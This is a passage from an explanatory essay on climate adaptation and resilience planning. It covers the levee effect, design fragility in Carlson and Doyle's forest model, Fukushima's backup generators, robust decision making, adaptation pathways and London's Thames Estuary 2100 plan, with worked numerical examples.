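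The Danube is a stronger case. Its peak flow at the Achleiten gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres a second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, but damage in Germany and Austria fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the two floods, the countries had invested around €3.6 billion, built new defences, tightened building codes and reorganised their warning services. More residents also received the warnings and knew how to respond. But the 2013 peak was only 31% higher, and neither Barcelona nor the Danube was among the seven unprecedented cases.

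The study cannot show whether preparation backfired, because it has no comparison with similar places that did not prepare. Malmö's damage rose elevenfold, but nobody knows what the 2014 storm would have cost if the city had done nothing. The separate effects of hazard, exposure and vulnerability are also hard to measure, because only five pairs had a change in just one of the three. The scores depend on judgement, and a researcher who knows that a flood did great damage may rate the hazard as more severe. Kreibich and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a random 80% of the pairs and found similar correlations. A few unusual pairs are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this test wouldn't reveal a bias that the scorers shared.

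### The levee effect

In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White argued that flood losses depend largely on where people choose to build, and that levees can increase damage by encouraging people to build on flood plains. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

Suppose a town has €1 billion of property and a 1% chance each year of a flood that would destroy all of it. A levee reduces the chance to 0.1%, so the average yearly loss falls from €10 million to €1 million. If the levee then attracts enough building to quadruple the value of the property, the average yearly loss rises to €4 million. That is still less than half the original loss, but a flood that overtops the levee would now destroy €4 billion of property instead of €1 billion.

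The levee in this example made floods ten times rarer, so the average loss would exceed its old level only if the property grew more than tenfold. Climate change can lower that threshold. If the chance of a flood without the levee doubles to 2%, while the chance of one that overtops it rises fivefold to 0.5%, a fourfold growth in property would cancel the benefit. Van Dantzig's rule for dikes does not account for this, since it takes the value of the property as given. But people gain from living and working on the flood plain, so even a levee that raised average flood losses might be worth having.

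Researchers have since measured the effect. In the United States, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that towns spread faster over protected flood plains after levees were built, and that this acceleration was greater than in the surrounding counties. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s, and some stretches are better maintained than others. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found that people tended to settle where protection was better. When the river flooded in 2017, death rates were lower in the less protected areas, perhaps because people there were more used to floods. This was only one flood, and the areas may have differed in other respects, but the result fits Mehryar's warning in the LSE explainer that large flood barriers often create a false sense of security, so that people do less to prepare in other ways.

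A levee can also increase the danger for people it doesn't protect. The Global Resilience Partnership's *Resilience Science Must-Knows* (2025) notes that protecting one neighbourhood may worsen flooding downstream, because water that would have spread over the flood plain has to go elsewhere.

Reservoirs have a similar effect in droughts. Suppose a city uses 100 million cubic metres of water a year, and its rivers supply only 70 million in a drought. A reservoir holding 60 million covers the gap for two years. If the secure supply attracts new farms and suburbs, and yearly use rises to 130 million, the same reservoir lasts one year. When it runs out, the city is short of 60 million cubic metres a year instead of 30 million. Giorgos Kallis (2010) described this kind of cycle in Athens, where new supplies led to higher demand, which led to calls for more supplies. Cape Town's shortage may not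 have come about this way, because its second drought lasted twice as long as the first.

### Farmers who cannot afford to stop irrigating

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of the money already spent on it. In an experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), some buyers of theatre season tickets received an unexpected discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays over the next six months, although everyone had the same tickets. Mehryar applies the idea to farmers who have invested in large irrigation systems and are reluctant to abandon them even as rainfall becomes less reliable.

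Some farmers who keep irrigating are not making this mistake. Suppose a farmer borrowed €200,000 for pumps and pipes. Irrigated maize earns €30,000 a year after running costs, and olives, which need less water, would earn €25,000. The farmer is right to keep growing maize, regardless of the loan. If water restrictions reduce the income from maize to €20,000, olives become the better choice in the long run. But young olive trees take several years to produce a good crop, and the farmer has to repay the loan in the meantime, so debt can keep the farmer irrigating even without any error in reasoning.

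Governments can create the same dependence. In Navarre, northern Spain, the national and regional governments promoted and funded the Itoiz–Canal de Navarra, a dam and canal project to irrigate a large area. In *Farmers vulnerability to global change in Navarre, Spain*, Albizua (2019) used data from 22 villages to study how the project affected farmers' exposure to climate stress and changing crop prices. She judged it to be maladaptation, meaning adaptation that increases vulnerability. Because public money paid for the main works, the case is better evidence that irrigation changes who is vulnerable than that sunk costs distort farmers' decisions.

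### A forest designed for the wrong sparks

A system that fits known shocks very closely can be fragile when the shocks change, even if nobody moves in and nobody is in debt. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) illustrated this with a simple model of a forest.

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire spreads between neighbouring trees until it has burned every tree connected to the first. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold trees after a spark. Empty cells produce no timber, but a line of them makes a firebreak.

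In a model forest where trees grow at random on a grid, the yield rises with the number of trees until they fill about 59% of the cells. Beyond that, most of the trees are connected, and one spark can burn nearly all of them. Carlson and Doyle compared this with a forest designed by someone who knows where sparks usually land. They made sparks much more common near one corner of the grid and had a computer add trees one at a time, always in the cell that would raise the expected yield most. The resulting forest had small compartments where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare, separated by firebreaks, and its yield exceeded 90%.

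Most fires in this forest are small, but a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. The forest is also very sensitive to changes in where sparks fall. If sparks begin to fall evenly over a forest designed for an uneven pattern, larger fires become more common than smaller ones, because sparks are most likely to land in the largest compartments.

We can calculate the damage from designing for the wrong sparks in a smaller example. Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, and 90% of sparks land in its northern half. The forester can build enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 20 compartments. If all the compartments are the same size, every fire burns 50 trees. The best design for the known sparks has 15 compartments in the north and five in the south. A fire then burns about 33 trees in the north or 100 in the south, with an average of 40 for the expected sparks.

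If the climate changes and 90% of sparks land in the south, the average fire burns 93 trees in the specialised forest and still burns 50 in the even one. The specialised design is better only if at least 75% of sparks land in the north. But a forest with no firebreaks would lose all 1,000 trees to any spark. In this example, specialised preparation can therefore do worse than a more even use of the same resources, but it is still far better than no preparation.

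The forester can also gain some protection against the new pattern by allowing slightly larger fires under the old one. With 13 compartments in the north and seven in the south, the average fire burns 42 trees instead of 40 under the old pattern, but 68 instead of 93 under the new one. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept less than the maximum yield in this way. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves a version of the model mathematically and finds that disastrously large fires become much less likely if the designer is averse to large losses.

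Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent forests or any other specific system. Real systems also rarely have a single designer, so *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the designer with many self-interested players who each make their own decisions. Carlson and Doyle's model also predicts that fire sizes follow a power law, with many small fires and a few enormous ones. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general version of the model produces this pattern only because it assumes other power laws. This objection does not affect the argument about fragility, since the example with 1,000 trees doesn't use a power law.

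### When a backup depends on the main defence

Carpenter and colleagues point out that engineers at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan chose where to put the backup generators on the assumption that the sea wall would hold. The wall was designed for 5.7 metres, so when the 14-metre tsunami of 2011 came over it, the water disabled most of the generators that were meant to cool the reactors.

Suppose such a wall has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year, and generators have a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are independent, both happen together about once in 100,000 years. If water that comes over the wall always floods the generators, both fail about once in 1,000 years, so the generators add no safety in a tsunami. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and the operators used it to keep Units 5 and 6 cool, but three of the other reactors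 melted down. Putting generators on higher ground would not have weakened the wall, so the plant was fragile less because of the wall than because the engineers were confident in it.

### Rice farms in Nepal and Spain

Rules, like firebreaks, can be closely fitted to familiar conditions. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* cites research on rice farming in Nepal and Spain, where focusing on fairly predictable fluctuations left farmers vulnerable to slower social and environmental changes.

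The Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal serves 120 households in six sections, according to Anderies in *Governance, Robustness, and Sustainability*. Rice needs the most water in the first two weeks, so the farmers have rules about which section gets water and for how long. In *Robustness, vulnerability, and adaptive capacity in small-scale social-ecological systems*, Cifdaloz, Regmi and colleagues (2010) built a mathematical model of the water level in each section and used it to show how rules that work very well for familiar shocks can fail in unfamiliar ones.

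Suppose each section in turn needs the whole flow for two days. The last section waits ten days and still gets its water within the critical two weeks. If the flow falls by half, each section needs four days and the last one waits 20 days. A schedule that had worked every year for generations would then ruin part of the crop, and the farmers would have to agree on a new one in the middle of planting.

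*Toward adaptation to climate change* reports that rice fields in the Doñana wetlands of southern Spain have to stay flooded while the supply of fresh water is deteriorating. KPBS (2017) reported from a station that pumps about 3,000 litres a second out of the Guadalquivir river for irrigation. Tides push salt water up the river, so the staff test the water every hour and stop the flow to the canals when it gets too salty. This works for a brief rise in salt, but if the river stays salty, the rice dies of drought. Farmers lost whole harvests at least three times in two decades. These losses show the risk of relying on a single crop that needs so much fresh water, but they don't prove that earlier adaptation made matters worse, because any farm that relied on this river would have suffered.

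Sometimes a well-adapted system fails for reasons unrelated to its adaptation. For centuries, farmers in north-west Murcia, also in Spain, irrigated small plots from springs and organised themselves to cope with variable rainfall. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies, large agricultural companies then moved in and pumped so much groundwater that its level dropped sharply. The farmers' preparation for dry years did not attract the companies, and better preparation would not have stopped them.

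### The canals of the Hohokam

Archaeologists can follow such systems for much longer. *The Cross-scale Interplay between Social and Biophysical Context* (Nelson, Kintigh and colleagues, 2010) compares irrigation societies in what is now the south-western United States. The Hohokam, who lived around present-day Phoenix, dug more than 500 km of canals from the Salt River. The canals protected them from local variation in rainfall and probably allowed two harvests a year. By some estimates, the canals supported 30,000 people.

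Hohokam farmers could repair the damage from an ordinary spring flood, but a large flood could bury the upper canals in sediment. The settlements also depended on trade with the surrounding uplands for game, wild plants and other goods. Around 1070 the trading network collapsed and migrants crowded into the valley. People ate a narrower diet, and anaemia became widespread. Between 1356 and 1384, the river had both very high and very low flows, a combination it had not had for over 500 years. By the mid-1400s the Hohokam had left the valley.

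The Zuni, in New Mexico, relied for centuries on small fields that caught rainwater running off the slopes. Until the thirteenth century, most of their settlements had no more than half a dozen households, which moved on after a few years or decades. When the climate shifted, they could farm elsewhere, and they still live in the region. But they supported a much smaller population and had to keep building new villages.

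These histories are weaker evidence against large canals than they first appear. Irrigation on the Salt River lasted at least 1,000 years, so few modern engineers would consider it a failure. The decline began almost three centuries before the extreme flows, so the floods cannot have started it. The Zuni themselves moved to irrigated towns in the late fourteenth century, and those towns lasted.

Margaret Nelson and colleagues draw a general rule from such cases, that "vulnerability cannot be eliminated from a system; it can only be moved". They call it a folk theorem, but it has a mathematical counterpart in the work of the engineer Hendrik Bode (1945) on feedback. Let S(ω) be the effect of a disturbance with frequency ω on a controlled system, divided by its effect without control. For a large class of stable feedback systems,

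∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero upwards. When control reduces the effect, the logarithm is negative, so it must be positive at other frequencies. If a controller halves the effect of disturbances over one band of frequencies, it has to double the effect over another band of equal width, or increase it by about 7% over a band ten times as wide. A canal system that smooths out yearly variation might similarly do worse in a flood that comes once in 50 years.

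However, Bode's result applies to linear systems that respond only after measuring a disturbance. People can act on a forecast before the disturbance arrives, store grain, or move house. Global figures also suggest that vulnerability can fall overall. Kreibich and colleagues cite an estimate that human vulnerability to climate-related hazards fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–2016, and economic vulnerability about fivefold. These figures don't rule out a future catastrophe, but they are hard to reconcile with a strict law that vulnerability can shift from one kind of event to another but never fall overall.

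### When preparation for a known hazard helps in a surprise

Some measures still help when an event exceeds anything planners expected. Warnings can get people out after a levee fails, and rules that kept houses off the lowest land reduce the damage. Weather services, which mostly forecast everyday weather, gave several days' notice of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

Institutions built for one hazard can also help with another. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. The government moved experienced staff to the outbreak from Nigeria's emergency centre for polio. They already knew how to trace contacts and manage field teams. The outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths. Other things helped, including doctors who quickly suspected Ebola and isolated the first patient, but Lagos did not have time to build such a team from nothing.

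Funds can be flexible in the same way. In Ethiopia, households belong to burial societies called *iddirs*, which cover the foreseeable cost of funerals. According to the Global Resilience Partnership, the societies also support members through illness. A government disaster fund can cover other emergencies only if its rules allow it, so a fund restricted by law to flood damage can't be used in an epidemic.

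Preparing for a known hazard also gives people a reason to practise. The Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that resilience fades when nobody uses it, because short-term efficiency usually takes priority. In Peru's Piura region, which floods repeatedly, the authorities improved forecasts and aid organisations ran evacuation exercises. A flood there killed 366 people in 1998, and another killed 159 in 2017, although the population had grown. The later flood was about 18% smaller, so preparation does not explain the whole drop in deaths. A town that rehearses flood evacuations every year is also better prepared for a chemical leak than one that never rehearses.

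### Which effect is stronger?

The answer depends partly on what the preparation is compared with. A town with a levee may be less safe than one that spent the same money on a lower levee, warnings and higher ground for its hospital, but that doesn't make it less safe than a town that spent nothing. A defence is usually worse than nothing only if it changes what people do, by drawing them into danger or leading them to neglect other precautions. The levee effect is therefore the best-supported way in which adaptation can backfire, although it makes a failure more damaging without necessarily raising average losses.

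The harm is greatest when a defence works almost perfectly up to a limit and then fails suddenly. After decades without a flood, people have good reason to build behind a levee but have learned little about what happens when it fails. By contrast, farmers who run slightly short of water every few years have more reason to keep a second crop or another source of income. The danger also grows when the investment is hard to reverse. A city can rewrite its evacuation plan in a month, but moving a district of 50,000 people takes much longer.

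Preparation is more likely to help in a surprise when it consists of skills, information or money that people can redirect. The Danube countries had both levees and warnings, which is probably one reason why a larger flood did less damage. Because they had both, it is impossible to tell from their experience how much each one helped.

Most of the evidence concerns familiar hazards that were larger than expected, such as the heavy rain in Malmö and the tsunami at Fukushima. A levee has little direct effect on an epidemic or a cyberattack, except that the money spent on it is no longer available. For completely new kinds of shock, the argument that adaptation weakens a society is therefore mostly about what else that money could have bought.

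## How are the two combined in one plan?

Most planners need both adaptation and resilience. London's engineers, for example, have to choose a height for their next flood barrier, knowing that their sea-level forecast may be wrong. They can look for measures that would still work tolerably if it is, and keep the plan open to change. They also need some protection against events that nobody forecast.

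### Five kinds of measure that tolerate error

The French economist Stéphane Hallegatte argued in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) that planners will not soon have the climate information they need to find the best design. He wanted them to treat the climate the way companies treat exchange rates, which nobody expects to predict, and he recommended five kinds of measures.

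No-regret measures are worth their cost even if the climate stays the same. For example, a water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water in any climate. In a set of slides, Hallegatte (2010) put better building standards and most disaster preparation in this group. Often, people haven't already taken these measures because the person who would pay is not the one who would benefit, as when a landlord would have to buy shutters to keep a tenant cool.

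Reversible measures let planners correct a mistake cheaply. A council that forbids building on a low-lying field can lift the ban ten years later, but if it allows a suburb there, it will find the suburb very hard to remove.

Safety margins make sense when extra capacity is cheap to add during construction. A wider drain costs little more while the trench is open. Copenhagen's water managers designed new drains for about 70% more runoff than the city then had, but most of the network was older and smaller. In July 2011 a cloudburst flooded much of the city and caused roughly €800 million of insured damage.

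Institutional measures, which Hallegatte calls "soft" adaptation, include insurance, warning systems and regular long-term planning. An insurer can change its premiums every year, while a town that builds a sea wall may have to keep it for 80 years.

The fifth approach is to shorten the life of an investment, so that its owner depends on a shorter forecast. A forester can plant trees that mature in 30 years instead of 90. The slides also list shorter-lived housing in hurricane-prone areas, with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable because a flimsy house is dangerous in a hurricane.

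### Robust decision making

Hallegatte's list helps planners think of measures, but they can't use it to judge whether a whole plan is good enough. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making so that planners could judge this without first agreeing on how likely each future is. A small example shows the steps.

A city's rivers supply 100 million cubic metres of water a year, and its residents use 90 million. Managers plan to enlarge a reservoir, which would add 10 million to the supply. They don't know how much the rivers will shrink or how fast the city will grow.

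They begin by defining failure, which here means that people need more water than the city has. Then they list what could vary. The rivers might supply as much as now, 10 million less or 20 million less. Demand might stay the same, rise by 10 million or rise by 20 million. Combining these gives nine futures.

Next they run the plan through all nine, and it fails in three. They look for what the failures have in common and find that the bigger reservoir fails when the drying and the growth add up to more than 20 million. It can cope with the worst drying if the city doesn't grow, and with the fastest growth if the rivers don't shrink.

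The managers then add a programme of leak repairs that saves 10 million cubic metres a year, and test the plan against the nine futures again. The revised plan fails only when the rivers shrink by 20 million and demand also grows by 20 million. The managers haven't had to judge the odds of any future until this point, and now they have to judge only this one. They can plan to build a water-recycling plant if both trends appear, or decide that this future is too unlikely to justify the expense.

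Real studies use hundreds or thousands of futures, and a computer searches for the conditions the failures share. Lempert and David Groves (2010) tested the plans of a water agency east of Los Angeles this way. The existing plan did badly mainly when the region became drier, imported supplies fell and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Plans that let the agency add measures as conditions changed did better.

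### Choosing the plan with the least regret

When there are only a few plans and futures, a table is enough. In the one below, a town is choosing between three sea walls. The figures are the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of euros. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the plan costs than the cheapest plan for that future.

| Plan | Slow sea-level rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
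|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 (0) | 240 (50) | 600 (360) | 360 |
| High wall | 220 (120) | 220 (30) | 240 (0) | 120 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 130 (30) | 190 (0) | 280 (40) | 40 |

The low wall is the best plan if the sea rises slowly, which may be the most likely future. But if the sea rises fast, the low wall costs €360 million more than the best plan. The wall on wide foundations, which the town can raise later, is never more than €40 million worse than the best plan. A planner who wants to limit regret would choose it, even though it is the best plan in only one of the three futures.

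Planners can do this without any probabilities. But even with probabilities, they can go wrong by designing for the most likely future. If slow rise has a 60% chance and the other two futures have 20% each, the low wall costs €228 million on average and the wall on wide foundations costs €172 million. If the other two futures remain equally likely, the low wall has the lowest average cost only when slow rise is more than about 86% likely.

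*Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, draws on interviews with World Bank project leaders and concludes that planners need several methods to choose from. Which one to use depends on the project's cost, lifetime and vulnerability, so a thousand simulations may be worth running for a dam but hardly for a street drain.

### Adaptation pathways

Wide foundations are useful only if somebody raises the wall in time. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) describe how to plan such decisions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They draw the plan like a metro map, where each line is a measure. A line ends where its measure no longer meets its objectives, and planners have to switch to another measure before that point.

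The end of a line marks a tipping condition, such as a sea level 50 cm higher than today's. (The term is unrelated to climate tipping points.) Because the condition is a level, not a date, planners can keep the same map when the forecast changes. If the sea rises faster, they only reach the end of the line sooner.

Planners also need to choose signposts, which are the things they will monitor, and a trigger, which is the value at which they start work on the next measure. The trigger has to come early enough to allow for the lead time, meaning the years needed to decide, design and build. If H is the level at which the present wall becomes inadequate, r is the yearly rise and L is the lead time, work has to start when the sea reaches

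H − rL

With a limit of 50 cm, a rise of 5 mm a year and a lead time of 20 years, the trigger is 40 cm. If the sea is rising by 10 mm a year instead, the trigger is 30 cm. If planners start work at 40 cm and the rise then speeds up to 10 mm a year, the wall will be inadequate for the last ten years of the work.

The map also shows which early choices close off later ones. If a council lets developers build right up to a dike, for example, engineers may have no room to widen it. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for the Netherlands. Its managers could raise the lake to store more water, let it fall further in droughts or persuade farmers to use less. Which path looked best depended partly on how people valued nature, farming and cost, so the map helped organise the political argument but could not settle it.

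### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has one of the best-known pathway plans. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, opened in 1984 to keep out storm surges from the North Sea. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on a plan for the rest of the century. The government approved the plan in 2012.

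The planners first asked what water level would overwhelm each defence, and then turned to projections. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that they planned for 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 but made sure that they could adapt the plan to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Climate models at the time left out some of the ways ice sheets can break up, so the scientists working on the high-end case also used other evidence, such as how fast the sea had risen in the distant past. The planners didn't need to know how likely a 2.7-metre rise was to check that London would still have a next step after each early one.

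*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the original plan's four main options: improving the barrier, improving it and adding land to store floodwater, building a new barrier, and building a barrier with locks. There are now seven, because engineers could build a new barrier at either of two sites downstream, with or without locks, or add locks to the existing one.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out how the steps fit together. Downstream of the barrier, walls and embankments must hold back storm surges alone, and some need to be 30 to 60 cm higher by 2040. Upstream, the walls only have to hold ordinary high tides, because the barrier closes against anything higher. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides will be too high for those walls, so the gates will have to close more often. Staff will then have less time to maintain the gates, and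 the barrier will become less reliable. To limit the closures, the Agency wants owners to raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm by 2050.

Engineers expect the existing barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm surges around 2070, so one of the seven options has to be working by then. The Agency will choose by 2040. Four options, including an upgrade of the existing barrier and a new barrier without locks at either site, have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The storage option would need more reliable flood forecasts. Barriers with locks are too expensive to justify on current projections, but the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. By then the gates may have to close on so many tides that ships will need another way through.

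The plan protects some places more than others. In some marshes of the outer estuary, the Agency will maintain the defences but not raise them, and accepts that floods will become more frequent. It also plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, which will increase the risk in parts of west London. It wants people in these places to prepare emergency plans and make buildings easier to repair after a flood. These places therefore have to rely more on resilience, and less on adaptation, than central London does.

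Every five years, planners check the signposts, which include sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people on the flood plain. They update the plan every ten years. The review published in 2021 found that sea-level rise had accelerated and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher emissions scenario.

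The Environment Agency responded in 2023 by bringing the barrier decision forward from 2050 to 2040 and the deadline for raising upstream walls forward by 15 years, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It kept all the options open, and the required wall heights stay the same if the deadlines move again. The planners noticed a change and brought the next step forward without starting again, which is how a pathway plan should work.

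The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year review on 6 August 2026, according to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023, since updated). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed the report and quoted the Agency's flood director, Caroline Douglass, who said only that the Agency was "actively assessing options". The Agency's guidance, last updated in December 2025, gives 2040 as the date for the decision and 2070 for the new system.

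If construction takes 30 years, a decision in 2040 would produce a working barrier in 2070, with no time to spare. For a barrier to be ready between 2050 and 2060, the decision would have to come between 2020 and 2030. So if the officials are right, the trigger may already have passed.

The number of closures supports the same conclusion. The Agency's analysts want to keep the average at or below 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. The gates have closed more than 221 times since 1982, or about five times a year on average, but they closed 50 times in 2013–14, mostly to relieve river flooding. The Financial Times reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher upstream walls that are meant to reduce them. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the Agency doubt whether raising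 those walls is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

### Kelder's three layers

Pathways put measures in order over time. Kelder and colleagues, whose methods for finding unprecedented weather were described earlier, instead sort measures by how deeply they change a society, using a pyramid with three layers.

Reactive adaptation, at the top, covers warnings, evacuations and disaster response in the days around an event. Incremental adaptation, in the middle, improves what already exists, for instance by raising a dike. English water companies do this when they test their supplies against a drought expected only once in 500 years. Transformative adaptation, at the base, changes the conditions that make people vulnerable, such as poverty, bad housing or a neglected health service.

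If a society does little at the base of the pyramid, it has to rely on dikes and emergency crews. But transformation takes decades, so Kelder and colleagues say that reactive measures may matter just as much for extreme weather in the next few years.

The Caribbean hurricanes of 2017 show how the layers differ. After Hurricane Luis struck Sint Maarten in 1995, the power company put cables underground, and in 2017 it restored electricity to most districts in less than a week. Some towns in Puerto Rico, where the grid had suffered decades of mismanagement, waited up to six months. Puerto Rico is also far larger and more mountainous, so the buried cables explain only part of the difference, but burying them was an incremental measure that worked. Many poor residents of Sint Maarten still live in informal housing that storms easily damage, and people in informal settlements received no support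 to rebuild. Providing safer housing and support to rebuild would be a transformative change.

Dutch cities are starting to apply the layers to heat. The national heat plan has clear actions only for yellow and orange warnings, because officials used to think they would never need to respond to anything worse. They are now discussing a reactive measure for red warnings, small cooling shelters in neighbourhoods. Awnings and shady parks are incremental measures, though they may do little at 45°C. Redesigning the health service to cope with that temperature would be transformative.

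The layers don't exactly match the distinction between adaptation and resilience. An incremental measure usually depends on a forecast, while better housing and health care help in many kinds of shock and so add to general resilience. Reactive measures can serve either purpose, since an evacuation plan may be specific to floods but the people who run it can do other work. Kelder and colleagues offer the pyramid as a way of thinking and don't test whether places with a broad base cope better. They also admit that there is no blueprint for transformation, which critics find vague.

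### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme is the Netherlands' national plan for flood protection, fresh water and building in a changing climate. Its planners use adaptation pathways and review their main decisions every six years. According to Kelder and colleagues, the programme has recently adopted the pyramid to set local adaptation goals and targets.

This adds to an older Dutch scheme for floods alone, which also has three layers. The first is dikes, the second is land-use planning to reduce the damage if a dike fails, and the third is emergency response. Dordrecht, for example, is on an island, and few of its residents could leave in time before a flood, so planners there have looked at how people could shelter on the island's higher ground.

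The older scheme puts dikes first and uses other measures to make up for what they can't do, which suits a country where a single breach could flood hundreds of thousands of homes. The pyramid starts with how people live, which makes more sense for heat or cloudbursts, because dikes can't stop them. A municipality can use both schemes as long as it decides which hazards each one covers. But the pyramid could also be used to relabel existing projects. For example, a town could plant a few trees, call this transformative, and meet its target without becoming much safer.

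### Where these methods can fail

All these methods test plans against a list of possible futures, so they provide no evidence about how a robust plan would perform in a future that nobody listed. Whoever chooses the futures, including the extremes, also has considerable influence over which plan counts as robust. If someone adds a fourth, very fast rise to the table of sea walls, in which the high wall costs €500 million and the wall on wide foundations costs €650 million, the largest regret for the wall on wide foundations becomes €150 million. The high wall's largest regret is still €120 million, so the high wall is now the robust choice.

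Adding more futures of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. The managers in the water example could test a million combinations of rainfall and population growth and still miss a chemical spill that closes the river. Robust decision making and pathways are methods for deep uncertainty and help much less with unawareness.

One weakness of signposts is that some changes are hard to detect until late. Rare floods, for example, are a poor signpost. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1%, there is a 74% chance that a town will have none in 30 years. If climate change has doubled the yearly chance to 2%, there is still a 55% chance of having none. Thirty years without a flood are therefore weak evidence that the danger hasn't doubled. Planners do better to monitor something earlier in the chain of causes, such as the amount of rain in ordinary storms or the average sea level, which moves slowly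 and which tide gauges measure well.

Monitoring also helps only if planners have time to respond. An ice sheet could begin an unstoppable retreat well before the sea rises enough to trigger the next step in a plan. The Environment Agency can check every year how often the Thames Barrier closes, but building a new barrier would take at least a couple of decades.

Deferred decisions can also lapse. Officials who put off a choice until 2040 leave it to people who may have other priorities and may not remember why the date mattered. Meanwhile, someone may build on the land the plan would need. The Environment Agency is considering 4 square kilometres at one possible barrier site and 7 square kilometres at the other. It wants to secure the land it needs by 2050, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. Until it chooses, it has to secure land for every option.

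Funding is at least as uncertain. The Environment Agency promised to publish an investment strategy by 2025 proposing how to pay for a replacement barrier. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the agency was still exploring ways to fund the work. According to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisers had already asked then environment secretary Thérèse Coffey for a long-term funding solution and for the plan to have legal force in local planning. A pathway without a budget or anyone responsible for it can become an excuse for delay, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government is being patient or just putting off the expense.

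### Preparing for what is on nobody's list

Planners can't add a measure for every event they didn't foresee, but they can reduce the damage if something they built fails, whatever the cause. Davis, in *Envisioning Positive Futures*, calls such measures "safe to fail", which is close to the "safe-fail" design that Holling described.

It is most important that a dike doesn't break when water flows over it. If water 10 cm deep pours over a one-kilometre stretch for three hours, about 600,000 cubic metres get in. Spread over a district of 20 square kilometres, that is 3 cm of water. If the dike breaks and water 3 metres deep runs through a 100-metre gap for 12 hours, up to 38 million cubic metres could get in, enough to cover the district to almost 2 metres. Engineers can make a break less likely by giving the dike a gentler inner slope and a tough covering of grass or concrete. This helps whether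 the flood comes from a storm larger than anyone forecast or from a gate that somebody forgot to close.

Designers can also choose where the water goes. Copenhagen's plan, made after the flood of 2011, uses streets and parks to carry and store the water that its pipes can't hold. It aims to keep water on the streets no deeper than 10 cm in a 100-year storm. In the Overdiepse Polder in the southern Netherlands, the government moved farms onto mounds and lowered the dike along the river, so that high water now spills over farmland before it threatens towns. Landowners need to agree to this in advance, since a design that fails safely for a city may flood their fields.

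Reserves help with a wider range of shocks, and planners can decide how large they should be without knowing what will cause the shock. A hospital manager can't list everything that might cut off the electricity, but can still ask how the hospital would manage for three days without it. A plan for that outage also covers causes the manager never thought of. Davis makes a similar case for backup systems, but acknowledges that they conflict with the usual emphasis on efficiency. A backup also adds little if the same event can disable it too, as happened with generators at Fukushima.

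Planners can also test reserves against combinations of events that have never happened together. Kelder and colleagues describe a study that combined the 2019–21 locust plague in the Horn of Africa with the poor harvests and export bans of 2007–08. In that scenario, many countries in the region lost a third of their food imports, and their stocks could not make up the difference. A government that sees this result can build up its stocks or arrange other suppliers, and both would also help in a shortage with a different cause.

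Exercises let people practise decisions they can't write down in advance. Most organisers base them on past disasters. Kelder and colleagues see this as a gap, because staff then rehearse for events they already understand. Dutch disaster managers have begun holding exercises for unprecedented heat. They work from a diagram of how the heat could strain a city's power, water, transport and hospitals at the same time, and leave hospital staff too ill to work or unable to travel in.

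An organiser can go further by keeping the scenario secret, or by taking away something the team relies on halfway through, such as the telephone network or the person in charge. The team still faces only what the organiser has imagined, so this is an imperfect test of how it would handle a problem nobody foresaw. But it can reveal weaknesses that would matter in any emergency, such as only one person knowing the password for the warning system.

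## How should a limited budget be divided between them?

A city that has tested its plans against many possible futures still has to decide how much to spend on a sea wall and how much on reserves, trained staff and other general capacity. Economists have ways to compare the two, but all of these depend on a judgement about how often unforeseen shocks will come and how bad they will be, which nobody can measure. A rough guess is still much better than assuming there will be none, which is what a city in effect does when it spends everything on hazards it can name.

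### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

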